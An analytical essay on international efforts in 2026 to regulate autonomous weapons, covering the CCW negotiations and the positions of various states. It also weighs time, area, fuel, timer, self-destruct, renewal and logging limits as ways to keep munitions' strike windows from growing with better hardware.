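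The adopted text probably omits the rule against a weapon changing its own parameters. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to keep the rule, and the UN transcript for 4 September shows Türkiye commenting on it a few hours before the adoption. But France listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the text.

Even the measures that survived have little legal force. Türkiye said that the report created no new obligations and that "must" referred only to duties each state already had. A post from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, concluded that the report does little more than repeat existing law.

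### The November conference

In October 2026 a resolution calling for negotiations received 163 votes in favour in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Such resolutions are not binding, but they show how many governments would like to start negotiations.

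The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules, but the proposal failed because all 128 parties have to agree, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. They left its legal form open, and the experts may recommend one, including a binding protocol, according to A News.

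Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because governments had never before agreed to develop an instrument on these weapons, but the mandate does not commit them to binding rules, let alone to a limit on how long or over how large an area a weapon may operate.

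### What governments want and why

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that includes its proposed bans and its limits on targets, area, duration and scale. It argues that commanders cannot foresee a weapon's effects well enough over long periods and wide areas. It also worries that armed groups would acquire weapons that target people and that police forces would start to use them.

Austria and South Africa both want a treaty. Austria told the preparatory meeting that without one, each country would develop its own interpretation, which could undermine the law. It also argued that another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. South Africa thought it would be hard to justify returning to open-ended discussion after more than ten years. Support for negotiating grew from just over 40 states at the beginning of March, by Varella's count, to 76 in September,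 by Human Rights Watch's. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, more than half its members. Ukraine was also open to a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, even though its army would have to follow the limits during a war.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies in full and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide how to control its own. It also wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it can block any outcome. Advocacy groups told the Associated Press that Russia did most of the obstructing in November.

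The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March, but it has focused more on the wording. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that American delegates argued in 2025 that the law of war does not specifically require human control. Britain agreed but replied that armies need such control to obey the law. In March 2026 the United States proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

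Pakistan's delegate identified the problem with such wording for anyone who wants limits on time and area. He said that care describes how a person behaves, while capacity is the ability to act. A commander who studied the map carefully before launching a munition with no time limit and no way to recall it would have shown care, but would have no capacity to stop the attack if a convoy of refugees came down the road.

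In September the American delegation asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, more meetings each year, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to autonomous weapons. It would be valuable for states to share the time windows their armies authorise, but voluntary reports are unlikely to include the most important cases.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did. The 163 votes suggest that many states would join them. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against this route because it could deepen divisions. The states that voted no would probably stay out. Such a treaty would not have bound Russia when its drone flew into Zaporizhzhia. Past bans have sometimes influenced states that refused to sign them, but they have had hardly any influence in the war in Ukraine.

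### The objection that any figure is arbitrary

None of these proposals sets a numerical limit, and there is a serious argument that none should. A two-hour limit on an autonomous weapon's search, for example, would be far too long in a city, but over an empty stretch of ocean it might end a search for a warship even though the search posed almost no danger to anyone else. Diplomats would choose the figure by bargaining, and it would probably resemble what the strongest armies already do, much as the 30-day limit set in 1996 suited mines already in service.

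Several governments object even to general measures on similar grounds. Canada thinks the appropriate measures depend on the circumstances. Singapore raised the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. That is a good objection to requiring constant supervision, but not to limiting how long an air-defence gun stays in automatic mode.

There is no good reason to let a drifting mine stay live for 60 minutes rather than 55 or 65. But because governments settled on 60, nobody has to argue about the limit during a war, and a navy whose mines are still live after three hours cannot defend itself by saying it judged the context differently.

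A numerical limit could also apply alongside the standard. The commander would have to satisfy both, so the window would be the shorter of the legal maximum and the period over which the commander can foresee the effects. In a city the standard would cut the window to a few minutes, or rule out the attack. Elsewhere the maximum would matter most when a better munition becomes available and someone suggests using its full endurance. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) argued for legal duties to control the time, duration and location of every use, and a maximum could be added to such duties.

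Setting separate limits for towns, open country and the sea would answer much of the objection to a single limit for all places, although armies would then disagree about where a town ends. A limit in hours would let munitions search more ground as they became faster and their sensors wider. A limit of 100 square kilometres searched, counting repeat passes, would prevent this.

The objection is strongest on enforcement. Investigators can take apart an unexploded mine and see whether it has a self-destruct fuse, but they usually cannot find out what time window a commander set for a munition that has blown itself up. A maximum that exists only in orders would depend on the honesty of the army that issued them. The 1907 and 1996 limits apply to how a mine is built. A maximum for autonomous weapons would be easier to check if governments wrote it the same way, as the longest search the software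 will accept.

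## Limits built into the weapon and into command routine

A maximum search time set in software is one way to keep a weapon's limits fixed as its hardware improves. Engineers can also limit the weapon through fuel, clocks and maps, and commanders can require renewals, signatures and records. Each measure counters a particular premise of the ratchet argument and can fail in its own way.

### Fuel, clocks and maps

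The simplest limit is a small battery or fuel tank. A munition that can fly for only thirty minutes has no spare endurance for an army to use later. Crews can limit a larger munition by loading less petrol. If the target area is 60 kilometres away and the munition flies at 120 kilometres an hour, fifty minutes of fuel allows half an hour of travel and twenty minutes of search. Wind makes this limit imprecise, because a tailwind of 30 kilometres an hour would extend the search to 26 minutes and an equal headwind would cut it to ten.

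A small fuel tank also shortens supervised flights, so an operator watching a building may not have time to see a family come home. The limit also lasts only until the army buys a model with a larger tank.

A timer can lock the warhead when the strike window ends, and the munition can still fly home or keep filming. The army still gets some use from the endurance it paid for, so it has less reason to devote it to autonomous search. If the software also blocks launch until someone enters a time limit, a better battery can't lengthen the strike window by default.

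Designers have to decide when a weapon's timer starts. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than while it is armed and searching, which is a reason to start the timer on arrival. But the commander's information also goes out of date during the journey. After an hour's travel and twenty minutes of search, it is eighty minutes old. A deadline such as "no strikes after 09:40" covers both travel and search. Timers are probably the most dependable of these devices, since an ordinary quartz clock needs no outside signal and drifts by less than a second in nine hours. Their weakness is that an officer may routinely enter the longest time allowed.

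An engagement area drawn on a map stays the same size when the weapon gets a faster engine, but the weapon needs an accurate position to stay within it, and armies jam satellite navigation as well as radio links. A cautious designer would shrink the area as the position becomes less certain. If the position could be wrong by one kilometre, the software would permit strikes only in the inner three-by-three-kilometre square of a five-by-five-kilometre box, or 36% of its area. If the position could be wrong by 2.5 kilometres, it would permit none. Shrinking the area doesn't help against false satellite signals, which can make a wrong position look precise.

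Boulanin and colleagues also suggest marking schools, hospitals and other sites on the map as places the weapon may not strike. This protects only sites the planners know about, so it would not protect a camp that refugees put up the night before.

### Strike caps and self-destruction

On a drone with several bombs, the software can withhold the second bomb until a person renews its authority to strike. In the earlier example with common targets, this would cut the drone's chance of a wrong strike in nine hours from 62% to 22%, the same as for a munition with one warhead. It also lets someone check what the first bomb hit, so a series of unseen mistakes is less likely to be mistaken for a clean record.

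A cap on each drone's strikes does little to restrain a swarm. Twenty drones with one strike each can make twenty strikes before anyone has examined the first. A shared cap would require the drones to exchange messages, which jamming may prevent, so a planner who wants at most five strikes might have to arm only five of the drones before launch.

Some devices disable the whole munition. Self-destruction blows it up, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation lets an essential part, such as a battery, run out. All of them work without a radio link, so they guarantee that the authority to attack ends even when jamming prevents a recall. Disabling a munition every time its authority lapses is expensive, which gives commanders a reason to ask for longer windows. A warhead that locks itself is cheaper if the munition can return. Boulanin and colleagues describe fail-safes that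 stop the weapon, destroy it or send it back to a set area when it crosses a boundary or malfunctions.

The ICRC wants self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanisms, with self-deactivation as a backup, in weapons that users cannot monitor and stop. If each mechanism fails once in a hundred times and the failures are independent, both should fail together only once in ten thousand times. The backup adds little if both mechanisms rely on the same circuit, because one fault can disable both.

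The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS was looser. It called for users to be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" for the weapon to have one of these mechanisms. A munition that its operator could recall by radio would have satisfied this wording without a self-destruct device, even though jamming could block the recall.

The ICRC also warns that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. Instructions given before an attack are not enough either, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues once it begins. Suppose a munition will destroy itself after two hours, and ten minutes after launch the commander learns that a hospital is evacuating patients through the area. The commander must order a recall if one is feasible, and may not rely on the timer to end the search 110 minutes later.

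### Parts and settings

Limits differ a great deal in how much work it takes to raise them.

| Limit | What it takes to raise it | What investigators could find in wreckage |
|---|---|---|
| Battery or fuel tank | New parts, perhaps a new airframe | Its capacity |
| Fixed delay in the fuse | A new fuse in every munition | The delay |
| Maximum window in software | An update, possibly to the whole stock overnight | The maximum, if the memory survives |
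| Window for one launch | A few keystrokes | The setting, if the memory survives |

Physical limits are harder to change quickly than software limits, and easier to check. The update system that lets a company correct recognition errors several times a day could also raise a time limit set in software from two hours to nine. But a fuse with a two-hour delay allows the same two hours over a town as over the open sea, while software can set a separate maximum for each.

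Engineers could make a software limit easier to lower than to raise. For example, any officer might be able to lower it, but raising it would require digital signatures from both the operational command and the legal staff. This would work against the premise that lowering a limit is harder than raising it. It would not stop a defence ministry that wanted a higher limit, since the ministry could order both offices to sign. The maker could also write the maximum into memory that nobody can alter later, which would make it nearly as rigid as a fuse, with the same disadvantages.

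### Renewal, rank and written reasons

Commanders can also make short windows the default by letting authority lapse unless a person renews it. An extension then can't become the normal setting just because nobody ended it.

Renewal in flight depends on a working link and an attentive operator. Boulanin and colleagues describe research showing that people monitor a system less closely the more reliable they think it is. If a person rubber-stamps the software's choices, they argue, the weapon is in effect autonomous. The same could be said when an operator renews without checking.

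A staffing formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Ten munitions with one warhead each would need 21 people. That seems excessive for cheap munitions, but it shows how much a single operator controlling all ten would have to handle.

A unit's general permission to use long windows can also expire, and jamming the munitions doesn't prevent this. Suppose a unit normally uses twenty-minute windows and gets permission for two-hour windows during a month of jamming. If the permission expires every fourteen days, the window returns to twenty minutes within two weeks of the jamming's end unless a senior officer renews it, and nobody has to argue for the reduction. Expiry is the most direct way to stop temporary extensions from becoming permanent, though it fails if the officer renews them out of habit. The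 military would also still have to pay for the extra munitions that shorter windows require.

Requiring a higher rank to approve longer loiter times makes it less likely that a tired officer will copy the endurance figure from the data sheet. A battalion commander might be able to authorise twenty minutes, a brigade commander an hour, and only a general anything longer. Officers could avoid asking a general by requesting 59 minutes, and a general might delegate the power to subordinates during an offensive. A senior officer who relies on the unit's own reports may also approve whatever the unit wants, as NASA's reviewers did with the shuttle.

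Boulanin and colleagues recommend spreading decisions among several people so that they can check one another, but warn that dividing roles badly can weaken control. In *Operationalising human control*, published in Grounded Curiosity, the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina writes that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. A general who approves two-hour windows on Monday, for example, cannot be sure that the road will be empty on Tuesday.

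Requiring a written reason for each extension makes it harder to justify one long window by citing the previous one. The form should require a fact about the place or the mission and a condition that would end the extension, such as "until the link in the northern sector has held for three days", so that a reviewer can tell when the reason no longer applies. Units will probably start copying old forms, but an inspector who finds the same sentence on forty of them will at least know that nobody is considering each case.

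### Reviews and logs

According to the ICRC, states must review a weapon again when a modification changes its function or effects, for example when machine learning alters how it selects or attacks targets. It is less clear whether a bigger battery requires a new review, because the munition would recognise and attack targets in the same way as before, though over more ground and on older information.

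An army could remove the doubt by requiring a new review whenever endurance, speed or swath rises by more than 10%. It would have to compare each version with the last one lawyers reviewed, not with the previous version. Otherwise, eight successive 9% increases would almost double the endurance without a review. The lawyers should also examine modes the army doesn't plan to use, since a munition bought for supervised flights may need only a change of setting to search alone.

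Such reviews would address the premise that armies will use the endurance they have paid for. The ICRC doesn't think these reviews are enough on their own, partly because states disagree about which limits existing law requires. Frequent software updates are another problem, because lawyers could not properly review several versions a day.

A unit could check whether any of these limits were working by keeping logs. For each launch, it would record the munition's endurance, the authorised window and the reason for it, the state of the link and, where known, when the search actually ended. If 180 of 200 launches used the longest window the software accepts, the programmer's maximum has replaced the commander's judgement. As the ICRC noted in its comments, the draft report of July 2026 would have required weapons to function in a traceable way, but that is not the same as requiring a record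 of commanders' decisions.

A log cannot record what a munition hit if nobody looked. In the earlier example, a unit had a 74% chance of knowing of no wrong strikes after thirty flights. If the army inspected ten of the thirty strike sites at random and recognised every mistake there, that chance would fall to 29%. Inspection is much harder behind enemy lines, where drones might photograph a crater but not establish whose truck was hit.

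### What a longer window should cost

In the error model, the expected number of false declarations, in which the software mistakes a lookalike for a target, is q·N multiplied by the ground searched. To allow a longer window without raising that number, a commander has to choose a smaller area, a narrower target profile or an emptier environment.

The invented munition described earlier searches 100 square kilometres an hour. It can fly for an hour, and the commander uses all of that time. A new battery then doubles its endurance.

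| Choice | Window | Ground searched | q | Lookalikes per sq km | Expected false declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old battery | 1 hour | 100 sq km | 0.005 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New battery, no other change | 2 hours | 200 sq km | 0.005 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Search less ground | 2 hours | 100 sq km | 0.005 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Narrower profile | 2 hours | 200 sq km | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Emptier place | 2 hours | 200 sq km | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
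| Some of each | 2 hours | 156 sq km | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The munition could search less ground by switching its sensor off half the time. Drawing a smaller box may not be enough, because a repeat pass can be as risky as a pass over new ground. If the sensor stays on over a box of 50 square kilometres, the munition passes over all of it four times in two hours. The expected number of false declarations is then between 0.25 and 1.0, depending on how often the sensor repeats the same errors from one pass to the next. A commander who doesn't know how often this happens should count every pass as new ground.

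A smaller box helps with outdated information, though, because halving the box offsets doubling the time window if changes on the ground are equally likely everywhere. A commander could therefore confine the munition to a box of 50 square kilometres and limit the total search to 100 square kilometres, enough to cover the box twice.

A narrower profile might require both the shape of a tank and the heat of a running engine. The munition would then miss more real targets, but the longer flight could still be worthwhile. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and there is one real target per 2,000 square kilometres, the expected number of correct identifications still rises from 0.045 to 0.07, because the munition searches twice as much ground.

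The rule preserves whatever risk the commander accepted before, and half a false declaration per flight is already a lot. It also relies on estimates from people who may want a longer window. Confirming the lower q would take about 1,200 test lookalikes, twice as many as before. An estimate of N is easier to distort, since nobody can be sure how many tractors will be out tomorrow.

This rule would still allow a longer window for a better sensor, since the improvement justifies the extra time, but not for a better battery. Hardware alone therefore does not set the window.

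In a 2020 joint report for SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues called for combining controls on the weapon, its environment and its supervision. They drew on a June 2019 workshop in Stockholm, where participants worked through imaginary missions on land, at sea and in the air and found that no single combination suited them all. According to the report, weapons that operate for long periods need narrower target profiles, tighter boundaries, fail-safes and more control over the environment. Where one kind of control is weak, the others must be stronger, but the report gives no formula for this trade-off.

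The ICRC (2022) also proposed combining limits, but it wants all of them to apply at once. For example, it would allow autonomous weapons only in places without civilians, so the absence of civilians could not justify a longer window. The ICRC's approach is safer where the estimates are poor. The army can use both approaches if it treats the ICRC's limits as a minimum and applies the trade-off only within them.

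### Jamming and wasted weapons

The main military objection to expiring authority is that it wastes weapons and rewards jamming, since an enemy who blocks the renewals can disarm a munition without shooting it down. Suppose a munition can search for two hours, its authority must be renewed every twenty minutes, and jamming blocks half the renewals. If the first missed renewal ends the authority for good, the munition searches for only about 39 minutes on average.

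A related objection comes from Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the popular idea of "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them. They prefer to build on mission command, which many Western armies claim to follow. Under mission command, leaders state their intent and the risks they accept, then trust subordinates to act on their own. For a munition, this would favour setting the limits at launch over requiring permission every twenty minutes.

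Part of the waste is avoidable. A missed renewal could lock the warhead only until the next one gets through, instead of ending the authority for good. With the same jamming, the average search time would rise from 39 minutes to 70. Renewal messages are also much harder to jam than video. A 200-bit message sent over ten seconds needs only 20 bits a second, compared with perhaps two million for video, so a transmitter of the same power can put 100,000 times as much energy into each bit. The message would need encryption and a time stamp so that the enemy could not forge or replay it. The person renewing the authority would also need another source of information, such as a scout, because the munition would not be sending pictures.

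Jamming is a poor reason to drop the other limits. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the risk of losing the link makes fail-safes and restrictions on targets more necessary. A commander who expects jamming could still authorise one long window at launch, if the area is empty enough and the target profile narrow enough to justify it.

Mission command still requires limits. Hepworth and colleagues include setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress, among its functions. A platoon leader who loses radio contact can see refugees on the road and work out that the commander would no longer want the attack. Because a munition with a fixed profile can't do this, an army's trust in the platoon leader is a weak argument for giving the munition the same freedom.

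The objection remains strong for a cheap one-way munition that hunts missile launchers under heavy jamming and cannot return to base. If civilians are nearby, the commander may be unable to justify a long window, and a short one will sometimes let a launcher escape.
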